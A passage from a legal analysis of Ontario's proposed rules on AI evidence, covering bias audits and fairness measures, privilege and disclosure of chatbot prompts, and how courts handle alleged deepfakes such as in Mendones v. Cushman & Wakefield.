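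A human witness is not enough, though. The videographer in Puloka, the Washington murder case, testified in person but couldn't explain how his software worked. An expert who only reads out a program's answer can take responsibility for choosing the program and typing in the measurements, but the court still needs test results to judge the answer.

There is also a case for some exceptions. Robson notes that the Civil Rules Review suggested a court-approved tool for standard financial calculations, such as lost income and the cost of future care, to reduce the need for experts. If both sides can see and change the assumptions, paying an expert to testify about the arithmetic is probably a waste. The Bar Association itself would let certificates replace live witnesses for some factual AI evidence.

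The line between factual and expert evidence therefore matters, because a party could avoid hiring an expert by calling the speed estimate a fact. The July text handled this well by basing the distinction on whether a person would have to be an expert to give the same evidence, as is usually the case for a speed calculated from skid marks.

The current position is unclear because the October 2026 summary, as Wilbur reports it, has no separate part on experts. The Committee may have merged the six requirements into the general test of validity and reliability, left experts to the existing law, or kept a provision that the summary doesn't mention.

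### Two kinds of bias

Some bias is useful. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI 'Bias' for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of autocorrect, which is designed to favour "the" over "teh". An AI system with no tendency towards likely answers would be useless. The October 2026 summary addresses two harmful kinds of bias.

Emory and Grossman use the term "selection bias" for sampling bias, the problem of unrepresentative data. They describe a program that learned to predict the outcomes of lawsuits using cases from certain jurisdictions and may do badly in others, where the law and the judges are different. Similarly, a program that learned to estimate speed mostly from highway crashes between cars could be wrong about a bicycle at a city intersection, even though no one has suffered discrimination.

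Discriminatory bias disadvantages people because of a characteristic that human rights law protects. Ontario's Human Rights Code covers characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. A program can discriminate without using any of these directly. Lindsay gives the example of a loan program that counts gaps in employment against applicants, which can disadvantage women because they are more likely to take parental leave.

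Something similar could happen in the collision case. Suppose the cyclist is a woman who can no longer work, and the driver's insurer uses a program to predict what she would have earned. If the program was trained on past salaries and treats career gaps as a sign of low future income, it may predict less for her than for a man with the same job. The prediction might even fit the salary data well, because women have earned less.

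A forecast can match the real world and still carry an old inequality into an award of damages, as in the cyclist's case. This is awkward for Emory and Grossman, who write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, meaning a mismatch between the system and the real world. The Law Commission seems closer to the truth when it warns that a system can be "valid", in the sense of working as designed, and still produce discriminatory results. A test of validity would not reliably catch the problem in the cyclist's case, so it is worth asking separately about discrimination.

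In other cases the two kinds of bias overlap, and an average can hide both. For example, an insurer might use a face-comparison program to argue that a person in a dashcam frame was driving. Suppose the program is wrong in 5% of comparisons for a group that makes up 90% of the test, and in 20% for the remaining 10%. In 1,000 comparisons, it makes 45 mistakes in the larger group's 900 and 20 in the smaller group's 100, an overall error rate of 6.5%.

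The vendor could accurately advertise an error rate of 6.5%, but the rate for a driver from the smaller group is 20%, about three times as high. The smaller group's rate is also less certain, because 20 mistakes in 100 comparisons are consistent with a true rate of anything from about 13% to 29%. A court could learn almost nothing about that group from a test that included only ten of its members.

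Differences of this kind have occurred in real systems. Lindsay cites a 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that most commercial face recognition programs falsely identified African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times more often than Caucasian ones. Programs have changed a lot since 2019, so those figures shouldn't be used against a current product, but they are a good reason to ask for its error rates by group.

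### Why one audit cannot settle fairness

A bias audit checks whether a system relies on skewed data or assumptions, or treats some groups worse than others. Fair treatment has several reasonable definitions, and a system often can't meet all of them.

A hypothetical program predicts which drivers will have another collision within five years. It rates 200 drivers, 100 in each of two groups, A and B. Half of group A will have another collision, but only a fifth of group B will.

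| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who will have another collision | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Correctly flagged as high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged as high risk | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of safe drivers wrongly flagged | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

The vendor could call the program fair because, in both groups, 80% of its flags are correct and it catches 80% of future collisions. But a safe driver in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B, and could reasonably call that unfair.

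The vendor could equalize the false flag rates, for example by wrongly flagging 16 safe drivers in group B instead of 4. Then 20% of safe drivers in each group would get a false flag, but a flag in group B would be correct only half the time. Better software would reduce the conflict, but the program can't equalize all three measures in the example as long as it makes mistakes and the groups have different collision rates.

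This choice was part of a well-known American dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a person charged with or convicted of a crime will reoffend. Grossman and Grimm recount that the news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that the program wrongly rated Black people as likely to reoffend about twice as often as white people, and wrongly rated white people as unlikely to reoffend about twice as often as Black people. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and argued that it showed no evidence of racial bias. Grossman and Grimm conclude that neither the public nor scientists agree on what makes an algorithm fair.

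Fixing a biased system can cause new problems. Emory and Grossman compare it to a Rubik's cube, where solving one side can disturb the others. If developers raise the scores of a group the program ranked too low, the size of the correction depends on their own assumptions.

An audit that reports the main error rates for each group is therefore much more useful in court than one that simply calls a system "fair", because the judge can look at the figure that fits the dispute. If the insurer offers a high-risk flag against a safe driver in group A, the important figures are how often the program wrongly flags safe drivers in that group and how often its flags are correct. The judge can understand an error rate such as one wrong flag in five without a general theory of fairness.

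### The dispute over a bias rule

In September 2025 the Ontario Bar Association pointed out that the proposed disclosure provision did not address bias, and the Law Commission proposed two changes to the expert criteria. Requirement (d) would call for "representative" data, and requirement (e) would make an audit for bias part of every valid method. The Commission's version of (d) also dropped "sufficiently", which would have made the test stricter, but the Commission did not explain this change.

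According to Lindsay, Lauwers said at the town hall on 27 October that bias was too complex for a rule because all AI includes bias and there is no agreed way to measure it. The minutes also state that bias can be very difficult to detect.

The first reason is weak because it mixes different meanings of the word. All AI has tendencies, but a rule can be limited to unrepresentative data and discrimination, as the October 2026 summary apparently is. The second reason is more serious. Lindsay replied on 1 December that scientists have no universal test of validity or reliability either, and that the Subcommittee had still required both. She called the distinction arbitrary. She added that courts decide discrimination cases even though the law has no fixed statistical measure of discrimination.

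This reply is good but incomplete. People may disagree about how many staged crashes are enough to validate a speed program, but they agree that it should get the speed right. They don't agree on what a program should get right to be fair. That disagreement is a reason not to write one measure into a rule, but the rule can still cover bias, because a party can report error rates by group without first deciding which measure is best.

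Lindsay also argued that testing for bias is already common. Canada's federal government requires departments to assess AI systems they use in administrative decisions, and New York City requires employers to audit automated hiring tools and publish the results. Ontario's guidance for public servants describes different checks for users with full access to a model and those who bought a commercial product, which suggests that a party could do some testing without the vendor's data.

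These examples show that audits are possible, but most of them apply to organizations that use a system repeatedly to make decisions about people. An expert who runs the same program in every case is in a similar position, unlike a cyclist who used an app once and could hardly afford an audit.

Her claim that AI evidence is "high risk" under existing regulatory models is less convincing. She relies on the European Union's AI Act and a failed Canadian bill, but the passages she quotes are about AI that courts or other decision-makers use to reach decisions, not evidence that a party offers and a judge can reject. High standards may still be justified, because evidence can change the result of a case.

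The Commission accepted that harmful bias won't arise in every case, and its December wording was more flexible than September's. A party would provide an audit only on request, though this duty would now apply under the disclosure rule as well as to expert evidence. Lindsay stressed that the aim was disclosure and that parties would not have to fix the bias.

Under the Commission's text, either the court or a party could trigger the audit, and a party apparently didn't have to give a reason. A wealthy insurer could demand one for a speed program that uses no information about people, just to make the cyclist spend money. Since the Commission was so concerned about access to justice, it would have done better to let the judge decide whether an audit was worth the cost.

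Bias had become a priority concern by October 2026, and no one has publicly explained the change. The change had begun by December 2025, when the draft rule on deepfakes referred to bias.

Emory and Grossman's article may have helped. The Law Society of Ontario's *Technology and Legal Practice 2026* (2026), the materials for an April conference, included the article in the same session as Lauwers's slides on admitting AI evidence. The article distinguishes harmless tendencies from statistical errors and discrimination, which answers his first objection from the town hall. This evidence is only circumstantial, and the Commission's arguments may have mattered just as much.

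The wording is still unknown. "Priority concerns" could mean that the proponent must provide evidence about bias, that the judge may ask for it, or merely that the rule lists bias as something to consider. Wilbur doesn't mention an audit, a measure of fairness or what happens if a party can't get the information from a vendor. It is also unclear whether bias would keep evidence out or only reduce its weight.

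If the insurer that used face-matching software to identify the driver has to provide error rates by group, the driver will learn about the 20% error rate without asking. But if the judge can only choose to order the insurer to provide them, someone first has to suspect that the advertised 6.5% doesn't apply to this driver.

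## Whether prompts must be disclosed

A chatbot such as ChatGPT may give two people different answers about the same records because they worded their questions differently, whereas a program that estimates speed should give the same estimate to any engineer who enters the same measurements. Good test results for the chatbot therefore don't show that a particular answer is fair.

### How a prompt can distort an answer

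Wilbur reports Lauwers's example of two prompts to an AI system about an employee. One is to compare the employee's productivity with that of their peers, and the other is to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. Lauwers says the results would be materially different.

Suppose the cyclist claims lost income, and the driver's insurer puts a year of the cyclist's monthly performance reviews into a chatbot. Nine are good and three are poor. The first wording would probably produce a summary of all twelve, while the second might produce a page about the three bad months. Every sentence on that page could be true, in which case checking it against the reviews would reveal only omissions.

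Real prompts can be much cruder. Koebler (2026) reports that an expert witness used ChatGPT to write a report defending 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. The article's title, *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, comes from the prompts. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* probably covers the same case.

If an expert starts by asking an AI for proof that the client is blameless, that prompt may skew the report. It is also evidence about the expert's impartiality, and an expert who wrote it will have trouble passing the "acid test" from White Burgess. But a careful expert might ask for the best case for each side in turn, so the opponent should see the whole conversation, not just one damaging line.

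Neither example shows how much the wording changed the answer. A slanted prompt may matter little if the answer is a date, but a lot if the task is to summarize a file or assign blame. A judge shouldn't assume that a slanted prompt made the output unreliable, or that a neutral-looking one was harmless.

### Two kinds of privilege

In Ontario, a prompt probably counts as a document for discovery, because "document" includes "data and information in electronic form". Blakes' *Prompts and Production* (2026) concludes that relevant conversations with a chatbot could easily qualify. Lawson Lundell's *Are AI Prompts by Company Personnel Producible in Litigation?* reaches the same conclusion about prompts that employees write at work.

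Conversations with AI can be important evidence. Blakes describes a Delaware case, Fortis Advisors v. Krafton, in which a chief executive used AI to plan how to avoid a payment the company might owe under a contract. The court treated the chat logs as evidence of bad faith.

The main exception is privilege, and two kinds matter here. Solicitor-client privilege covers communications between lawyer and client that involve seeking or giving legal advice and that both intend to be confidential (Camley, Scorer and Edmondstone, 2026, *When AI meets privilege*). It continues after the lawyer's work for the client ends, and Canadian Lawyer's *AI, privilege and litigation strategy* notes that lawyers now widely regard it as quasi-constitutional.

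Litigation privilege covers material created mainly for a lawsuit that is under way or reasonably expected, even if the person who created it isn't a lawyer. Law Times' *Your client is using ChatGPT. Is that a privilege problem?* gives the example of a client who writes a summary to support a claim for lost income.

So the answer depends on who wrote the prompt and why:

| Author and purpose | Solicitor-client privilege | Litigation privilege |
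|---|---|---|
| The driver's lawyer, planning a cross-examination | Only where the prompt reveals what the client told the lawyer in confidence | Very likely |
| The cyclist, preparing questions about the lawsuit for a lawyer | Arguable | Likely, unless using the chatbot gave up confidentiality |
| The cyclist's manager, writing a routine review before the collision | No | No |
| The cyclist's expert, preparing a report for trial | Unlikely | Doubtful once the cyclist relies on the report |

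Wilbur writes that solicitor-client privilege arguably protects prompts. Litigation privilege looks like the better fit for most prompts that reveal a lawyer's strategy, because a lawyer typing into a chatbot isn't communicating with the client.

### Rulings on AI conversations

Canadian courts had apparently not decided by mid-2026 whether a conversation with a chatbot can be privileged. Camley and colleagues had found no ruling as of April, and Muir, in *ChatGPT, do I have a case?*, found no leading Canadian authority in a survey up to June. American courts have ruled on the question several times and disagree.

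Rakoff (2026) ruled against privilege in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*. Prosecutors had charged Heppner, a company executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, Heppner used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on possible defence strategies, which he later shared with his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home.

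Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, gave three reasons why attorney-client privilege, the American counterpart of solicitor-client privilege, did not apply. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice, though Rakoff thought this was perhaps a closer question because Heppner meant to discuss the results with his lawyers.

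The work product doctrine, which resembles Canada's litigation privilege, did not protect the documents either. Heppner had acted on his own, and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he made them. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a lawyer's agent.

On 10 February 2026, the same day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan, Anthony Patti, ruled the other way in Warner v. Gilbarco. As *An overview of GenAI issues in the courtroom* recounts, Sohyon Warner was suing a former employer for discrimination and had been representing herself since falling out with her lawyer. The employer demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit, and she replied that ChatGPT was a drafting tool.

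Patti agreed with her. Paul, Weiss' *Federal courts reach different outcomes* quotes his remark that AI programs "are tools, not persons". He reasoned that if uploading material to an AI program waived protection, hardly any modern drafting would remain protected. In his view, a party waives work product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary or in a way that makes it likely to reach one.

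The facts explain part of the difference. Warner represented herself, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. The judges also disagreed about what confidentiality requires, and later rulings haven't settled the question. Muir describes a Colorado ruling, Morgan v. V2X, that protects the AI materials of people without lawyers. They may upload confidential information only if the AI provider's contract bars the provider from training on the information, keeping it or sharing it beyond what the service needs. In June, a Texas business court declined to follow Heppner because the state's rule on work product is broader.

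An Ontario court would probably reject at least part of Rakoff's reasoning. Robert Ben, a Toronto litigator, told Law Times that litigation privilege in Ontario protects material prepared for a lawsuit whether or not a lawyer prepared it. Blakes' *AI and legal privilege* also describes the Canadian protection as broader than New York's.

How courts will treat confidentiality is harder to predict. Ben expects Ontario courts to look at the person's purpose and expectations instead of treating every use of a consumer chatbot as a waiver. A British tribunal was much stricter in November 2025, saying that putting client letters into ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain". That is an exaggeration, since strangers can't ordinarily read a private chat. The provider's terms, which Rakoff examined, are a better guide to whether a chat is confidential. Ben still advises clients to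 assume that chats they start on their own are not privileged.

In Heppner and Warner, the people who wrote the prompts wanted to keep them private and were not asking a court to rely on the output. Ontario's proposal concerns output that a party offers as evidence, which makes keeping the prompts secret much harder to defend.

### Prompts written by experts

The leading Ontario decision on what experts may keep private is Moore v. Getahun, a 2015 medical malpractice appeal. The trial judge had ordered an expert to produce drafts and notes after learning of a 90-minute conference call between the expert and counsel. She also said experts should routinely document and disclose all changes to their reports.

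The Court of Appeal held that both steps were errors but did not affect the outcome. PCK IP's *Moore v Getahun, 2015 ONCA 55* quotes the test, under which a party can't demand drafts or notes of these discussions without facts that support "a reasonable suspicion that counsel improperly influenced the expert". McCague Borlack notes that the call alone did not come close to meeting that test.

The protection has limits. Mondaq's *Experts in the East* explains that the expert's report must contain the "foundational information" for the opinion and state the instructions the expert received. The second requirement would cover a lawyer's letter asking the expert to estimate the car's speed, but it doesn't clearly cover a prompt, which is an instruction the expert gives. If the lawyer wrote the prompt and the expert only pasted it in, however, it would seem to count as an instruction to the expert.

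An expert's prompt should be treated more like a protected draft if the expert used it only for editing, such as making a paragraph clearer. It should be treated more like foundational information if the expert used it to produce the figure in the report or to choose the evidence behind that figure, because the prompt is then part of the method.

An American court has reached a similar conclusion about choosing evidence. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell-related companies over flood risks at a petroleum terminal in Connecticut. Its expert is the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes. Her research assistant used ChatGPT to search the companies' documents for relevant ones, which she then reviewed.

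In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered the group to disclose the prompts or state under oath that there were none. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) says this appears to be the first such federal decision. The central reason, quoted in E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*, was that an expert's "methodology is fair ground for discovery", and narrowing down the documents was part of Oreskes's method. The group objected that she had used "search terms", not prompts. According to Dechert, the objection failed because the assistant had used the word "prompts" in a sworn declaration.

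A district judge upheld the order in November. *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (Donovan, 2026), an article drafted with help from ChatGPT, gives the date of the decision as 20 November and the compliance deadline as 18 December. The ruling's logic is sound even though it does not find that ChatGPT wrote Oreskes's conclusions or that they are wrong. A search that misses a relevant term can hide the documents that would have changed her mind. Arnold & Porter's *Emerging framework on AI prompts privilege and discovery* (2026) distinguishes experts' prompts from the conversations in cases like Heppner. The order offers little support for demanding a lawyer's own prompts.

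Disclosure also poses a practical problem. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that nobody kept a complete record of the prompts. An Ontario expert could cite Moore to argue that experts needn't document every change. But saving a conversation takes far less effort than logging every edit to a draft, and an expert who relies on a chatbot's answer should be able to show how they got it.

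### Lauwers's compromise

The October 2026 summary leaves prompts to the judge's discretion. "We're not going to make you disclose your prompts," Lauwers told Wilbur, but he said a court might refuse the evidence if the prompts are not disclosed, because the prompt could have distorted it enough to make it unreliable or invalid.

It isn't clear how this fits with the court's power to require prompts. Lauwers's comment suggests that, at least where a prompt is privileged, the judge could refuse to admit the evidence unless the party discloses the prompt, but could not order the party to disclose it. Such an order would override the privilege, while excluding the output would not.

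On that reading, the compromise preserves privilege, but the insurer can keep its prompt about the cyclist's work record secret only if it gives up using the chatbot's summary as evidence. Existing law has a similar requirement, since a party must disclose an expert's opinion before trial in order to use it. The insurer would also lose little, because an employee could read twelve reviews in an hour and summarize them without AI.

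Disclosing prompts could do much more harm to a cyclist without a lawyer who used one long conversation for everything. The same chat might contain the table of lost income and a question about the lowest settlement worth accepting. The judge should let the cyclist black out the settlement question, and the rule should say that disclosing some prompts doesn't waive privilege over the rest. Neither of Wilbur's accounts mentions such a provision.

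A well-advised party could get around the rule fairly easily. The insurer's lawyer could privately try thirty wordings, find an innocent-sounding one that gives a harsh answer, and run it again in a new conversation. The insurer would then disclose that prompt and keep the other attempts privileged. This would formally comply with the rule, but the judge would learn almost nothing about how the insurer had selected the answer.

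A judge could inspect the prompts privately, without showing them to the other side. This would protect strategy and catch a request to show that someone is 0% at fault. The judge would be less likely to catch subtly leading wording without help from the opponent or the opponent's expert. The judge would also see one side's plans for the case, so a judge other than the trial judge should read the prompts.

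An independent expert could instead put the same twelve reviews into the same system, using several neutral, plainly worded prompts and running each a number of times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If most of the results resemble the insurer's summary, the original prompt hardly matters and can stay secret. If they describe nine good months and three bad ones, the judge has a reason to exclude the summary without having to guess what the insurer asked.

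This test would also address the thirty private attempts, so it is the better test when the records are available and the stakes justify the cost. The driver and the cyclist might disagree about which prompts are neutral, and the vendor may have replaced the model since the insurer used it. But the cyclist wouldn't necessarily need an order or an expert to begin, because anyone with the reviews and access to the chatbot can ask it a fairer question and show the judge the answer.

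The final rule should not limit ordinary discovery. If the cyclist's manager used a slanted prompt to write a performance review before the collision, no privilege applies, and a party who has that prompt may already have to produce it if it is relevant. A general exemption for prompts could entitle the cyclist to less disclosure than the current rules do.

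## How a party would challenge evidence as fabricated

If the driver never left the voice message, demanding the prompts behind it would be pointless, because the cyclist insists that no AI was involved. The driver instead needs a way to dispute the recording's authenticity. The Subcommittee proposed one in July 2025, and Lauwers described a rather different one in October 2026. Most of the December 2025 wording is not public.

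### The July 2025 test

Under the July text, which the Law Commission of Ontario reprinted, a party could challenge the authenticity of evidence "generated or modified" by a system using AI. The judge would ask whether the trier of fact could reasonably believe the evidence and whether it "could reasonably be fabricated in whole or in part". If both were true, the judge would exclude the evidence unless the proponent showed, on a balance of probabilities, that its probative value exceeded its prejudicial effect.

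The question about belief probably adds little. A message that sounds like the driver passes easily. A fake too crude for anyone to believe would fall outside the test, but a judge can already exclude or ignore it.

The test's effect depends mostly on how judges read the words "could reasonably be fabricated". On a broad reading, almost any short recording could meet the test, even a genuine one, because voice-cloning programs exist. On a stricter reading, the driver would have to point to something specific about the message, such as a missing original. The Commission observed that courts have long experience with the word "reasonable" but less precedent on how a party shows potential fabrication. The July text also did not specify which party had to persuade the judge.

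The wording is also awkward because it would let the driver challenge only evidence that AI had generated or modified, which is what the two sides disagree about. A judge would presumably read this as evidence that AI had *allegedly* generated or modified. Even so, the test would probably not cover a message that someone had spliced together by hand from old recordings, and the driver may be unable to tell which method a forger used.

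### Where the test came from

The July test closely resembles one that Grossman and Grimm proposed for American federal courts. Under their rule, a challenger must show "that a jury reasonably could find" that someone used AI to alter or fabricate the item. The proponent must then show that the item's probative value outweighs its prejudicial effect on the challenger.

Grossman and Grimm explain the need for their proposed rule with an example. One party offers a voicemail that the other party supposedly left, and the other party calls it a deepfake. If each side has enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept its version, American judges ordinarily let the jury decide. Grossman and Grimm call this a "catch 22", because the jurors must listen to the voicemail to decide whether to disregard it, and may then be unable to put it out of their minds. Their rule would let the judge exclude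 the voicemail before the jury hears it.

They also wanted to avoid an existing federal rule, under which a judge can exclude relevant evidence for unfair prejudice only if that danger "substantially" outweighs its probative value. A supposed confession has so much probative value that the objecting party would seldom succeed. Ontario's ordinary test already lets a judge exclude evidence if its prejudicial effect outweighs its probative value, even if not substantially, so the new balance would mainly change who has to persuade the judge.

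Under Grossman and Grimm's rule, a challenger has to bring facts and can't rely on the general point that voicemails are easy to fake. They consider this safeguard an advantage of their rule, and the Subcommittee's July text lacked it. That text would have applied whenever "the court finds" that fabrication was reasonably possible, so a driver could have argued that the general point was enough.

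### Whether the balance measures the right thing

The Law Commission supported the July test in principle and agreed that the proponent should carry the burden, but it objected to weighing probative value against prejudicial effect. Those concepts usually concern what people may infer from an item, whereas the problem with a suspected deepfake is whether the item is real. A record of the driver's old speeding tickets, for example, might be genuine and still tempt a jury to blame the driver for being a careless person.

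The driver's apparent admission of texting at the wheel is highly probative if the voice message is genuine and highly prejudicial if it is fake. More damaging words would increase both the probative value and the potential prejudice, without helping the judge determine whether the driver said them.

*Deepfakes in Court*, a University of Chicago Legal Forum article about national security cases, argues that judges should consider both whether an item is more likely than not what it purports to be and what harm could follow if it is fake.

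Suppose the judge thinks there is a 70% chance that the message is genuine, and that admitting a fake would be three times as bad as excluding a genuine message. The expected harm from admitting it is 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, while the expected harm from excluding it is 0.7 × 1, or 0.7, so the judge should exclude it even though it is probably genuine. With those weights, the judge would need to be at least 75% sure that the message is genuine to admit it.

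The reply works where one mistake is much worse than the other, as it may be in national security cases. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, excluding a genuine confession hurts the cyclist about as much as admitting a fake one hurts the driver. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the required level of confidence falls to 50%, and the judge must again decide whether the message is more likely than not genuine. The Commission's objection is therefore mostly right for civil cases.

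The Commission would require the proponent to show why the item is "sufficiently reliable to put before the trier of fact", with any necessary limits on its use. This test rightly focuses the judge on reliability. It would also allow a judge to admit a known fake for a limited purpose, such as proving that the other party forged it, as happened in the Lenihan custody case. But "sufficiently" does not specify how much proof is needed, and the Commission's wording drops the July reference to the balance of probabilities. Limits on use are also poor protection if Lauwers is right that a deepfake still influences people after they learn it is fake.

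### The October 2026 presumption

The balance doesn't appear in the published accounts of the October 2026 summary. In Wilbur's description, the driver would instead have to show on a balance of probabilities that the message could reasonably have been AI-generated, and the cyclist would respond with evidence that it was authentic. The presumption of inadmissibility would apply only if the court then found undisclosed AI content.

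The driver has to show only that a fake is probably a reasonable possibility, not that the message is probably fake. If the driver can do this just by showing that voice cloning is common and convincing, every challenger will succeed at this stage. The final text should therefore make clear that a challenger needs evidence about the specific item in dispute.

Once both sides have presented their evidence, the judge could conclude that the message is genuine, that AI made it, or that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The presumption clearly applies if AI made the message, but it is needed least in that case, because a judge who has found that the driver never spoke the words would be very unlikely to admit them as the driver's confession.

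Cases in which the judge can't tell whether the message is authentic are harder, and they may become common as fakes improve. The message stays out if the cyclist has to prove that it is authentic, but comes in if the driver has to prove that AI made it. Wilbur doesn't specify in either account who has the burden of proof, although this will probably affect more cases than the presumption will. Grossman and Grimm quote an American draft that puts the burden on the proponent, who must show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

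Suppose Ontario judges can't tell whether the recordings in 40 disputes are genuine, and that 30 are genuine and 10 are fake. Putting the burden of proof on proponents would exclude all 40, while putting it on challengers would admit them all. The better choice depends partly on how many disputed recordings are fake, which nobody knows. It also depends on how many people make baseless challenges, because each baseless challenge adds a genuine recording to those in dispute.

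### The comparison with limitations cases

According to Law Times, Lauwers called the challenge procedure "a bit of a flip on onus" in June 2026 and compared it to what happens in limitations cases, which involve deadlines for suing. He didn't elaborate, but he was probably referring to a presumption in Ontario's Limitations Act, 2002.

For most claims, the deadline is two years from the day the person discovered the claim. The Act presumes that this was the day of the event, unless the person proves otherwise. Suppose the driver fled the scene, the cyclist learned the driver's name eight months later, and the cyclist sued 30 months after the collision. The driver can argue that the claim is six months late, counting from the collision. The cyclist must then prove the later discovery date, which was only 22 months before the lawsuit.

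If the AI rule works the same way, the cyclist would have to prove that the voice message was authentic, and a little supporting evidence would not be enough. That would give the driver real protection, but this reading is also the most likely to conflict with the lower threshold in the Evidence Act. Lauwers made the comparison offhand in a webinar and qualified it with "a bit of", so it is only weak evidence of what the final text will require.

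The comparison also has a weakness. In the limitations case, it is fair to make the cyclist prove when they learned the driver's name, because they know this better than anyone. But the cyclist may know nothing about how someone else made a voice message, and the driver is most likely to know whether they left it. The case for shifting the burden is stronger when the proponent made the recording, or at least controls the original file and can let an expert examine it.

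### Innocent editing and how to rebut the presumption

Suppose the driver did leave the message, but traffic noise makes it hard to follow. The cyclist uses an AI app to reduce the noise and doesn't think to mention it. The recording could then count as undisclosed AI content if the final definition includes enhancement.

The cyclist's innocent motive is a poor guide to whether the judge should admit the recording. The app may have only lowered the noise, or it may have turned a muffled "I wasn't texting" into "I was texting", which would make the recording false on the most important point.

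Recent guidance from the Canadian Judicial Council suggests a better approach. The Council oversees federally appointed judges, including those of Ontario's Superior Court. Mach (2026) reported the guidance on 20 October in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*. Lee (2026) explains in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* that it is not binding. For enhanced recordings, the Council advises judges to ask whether the original is available, whether the software only improved clarity or filled in missing information, and whether it could have changed words or a speaker's characteristics.

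Those questions would also help a judge decide whether a party has rebutted the presumption. If the cyclist produces the original and the words are the same, the failure to disclose has done little harm. The judge could let the cyclist disclose the editing late and treat the recording as acknowledged AI evidence, perhaps with an order to pay for the time wasted. The cyclist could also offer the original instead. The presumption is therefore most likely to cause injustice when the original is gone.

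Other records can sometimes make up for a missing original. Merminod and colleagues describe Breton v. Ministry of Health and Social Services, in which Quebec's access-to-information commission admitted certain AI-generated documents, partly because source documents corroborated them. The commission also relied on the flexible evidence rules of administrative law, so an Ontario court might be stricter. Still, if the driver's own notes recorded the same admission as an AI-generated transcript of the driver's call, the judge would have good reason to admit the transcript.

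The Ontario Bar Association agreed with the July test but said that it did not address hallucinations and other errors that AI introduces on its own. The association also wanted a procedure for accidental misuse, such as a mistake in the input or prompt. If the transcription tool added a sentence that the driver never said, the cyclist could argue that nobody had "fabricated" anything. The October description is better on this point because it depends on the undisclosed use of AI, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

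### A case in which the court caught the fakes

The best-known attempt to use deepfakes in a civil case is Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a landlord-tenant dispute in Alameda County, California. Ariel and Maridol Mendones, who represented themselves, asked for summary judgment (a decision without a trial) in March 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake videos and images lead to terminating sanctions* (2025) quotes the order of Judge Victoria Kolakowski, who suspected that AI had created or altered nine of the plaintiffs' exhibits.

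Two of the exhibits were videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. The speaker talked in a monotone, the picture looped, and the mouth did not match the words. Kolakowski also had a third video that appeared to show the real Haas, whose accent, gestures and pauses were very different from the speaker's. In another exhibit, a man appeared in colour against the black-and-white background of a doorbell camera picture. Kolakowski found that someone had inserted him into the picture.

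Maridol Mendones tried to blame Haas for the video testimony. Kolakowski replied that, if the metadata was accurate, one of the videos was recorded on an iPhone 6 Plus, which can't run Apple's AI features. This point is fairly narrow, because someone could have used other software and metadata can be false. The comparison with the real Haas was much stronger evidence.

Questions about the witnesses also helped. At a hearing on 12 June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the people in the suspect exhibits were dead or that she could not contact them, according to the judge's account, quoted by EDRM, an American e-discovery organization. In July, Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not end their case. They contested her tentative ruling but did not attend the hearing on 9 September, and she dismissed the case.

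The judge decided against referring the plaintiffs for prosecution, which she considered too severe and not remedial enough. Legal Tech News' *Alameda County Judge Says Plaintiff Used AI-Generated Fake Evidence, Tosses Case* (2025) quotes her as writing that dismissal would show the public that the court had "zero tolerance" for deepfake evidence. Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025) reports that a California judge upheld the sanction in November.

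The case suggests that Ontario's rule should allow judges to raise the issue themselves, as Kolakowski did. The July text provided only that "a party may challenge" an item, which would be little help to a driver who had no lawyer and didn't notice the problem. The case also suggests that the rule should allow a penalty beyond exclusion. If the only consequence is exclusion, a forger ends up roughly where they would have been without the fake.

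Mendones is weak evidence that judges can detect fakes without help, because these fakes were clumsy and Kolakowski had a real video for comparison. She also wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to determine whether other suspicious submissions were authentic.

### Claims that real evidence is fake

The opposite problem is the deepfake defence, in which a party says that genuine evidence is fake. Lawyers also call this the liar's dividend. Merminod and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron for the term. The claim becomes more believable as people learn more about deepfakes.

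R. v. Medow is the leading Ontario example. According to CANTECH Law's *That's not me, that's a deepfake!* (2026), police charged a man with offences including impersonating an officer and assaulting one during a traffic stop. The officer's body camera and the police car's camera recorded the encounter. The accused suggested that the footage had been altered or was a deepfake, as part of a police conspiracy to frame him.

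Justice Jones took judicial notice of (accepted without requiring proof) the "widespread proliferation" of technology that can make realistic deepfake videos. But he declined to infer that anyone had altered this video to incriminate the accused. The existence of two recordings would have made that theory harder to believe, since a forger would have had to change both consistently.

In R. v. Cheng, another 2025 decision of the Ontario Court of Justice, the court took a milder position. Lee reports that it agreed judges must consider carefully how much weight to give electronic exhibits because someone could have manipulated them. Both judgments fit the existing approach, in which a general worry about fakes rarely leads a court to exclude evidence.

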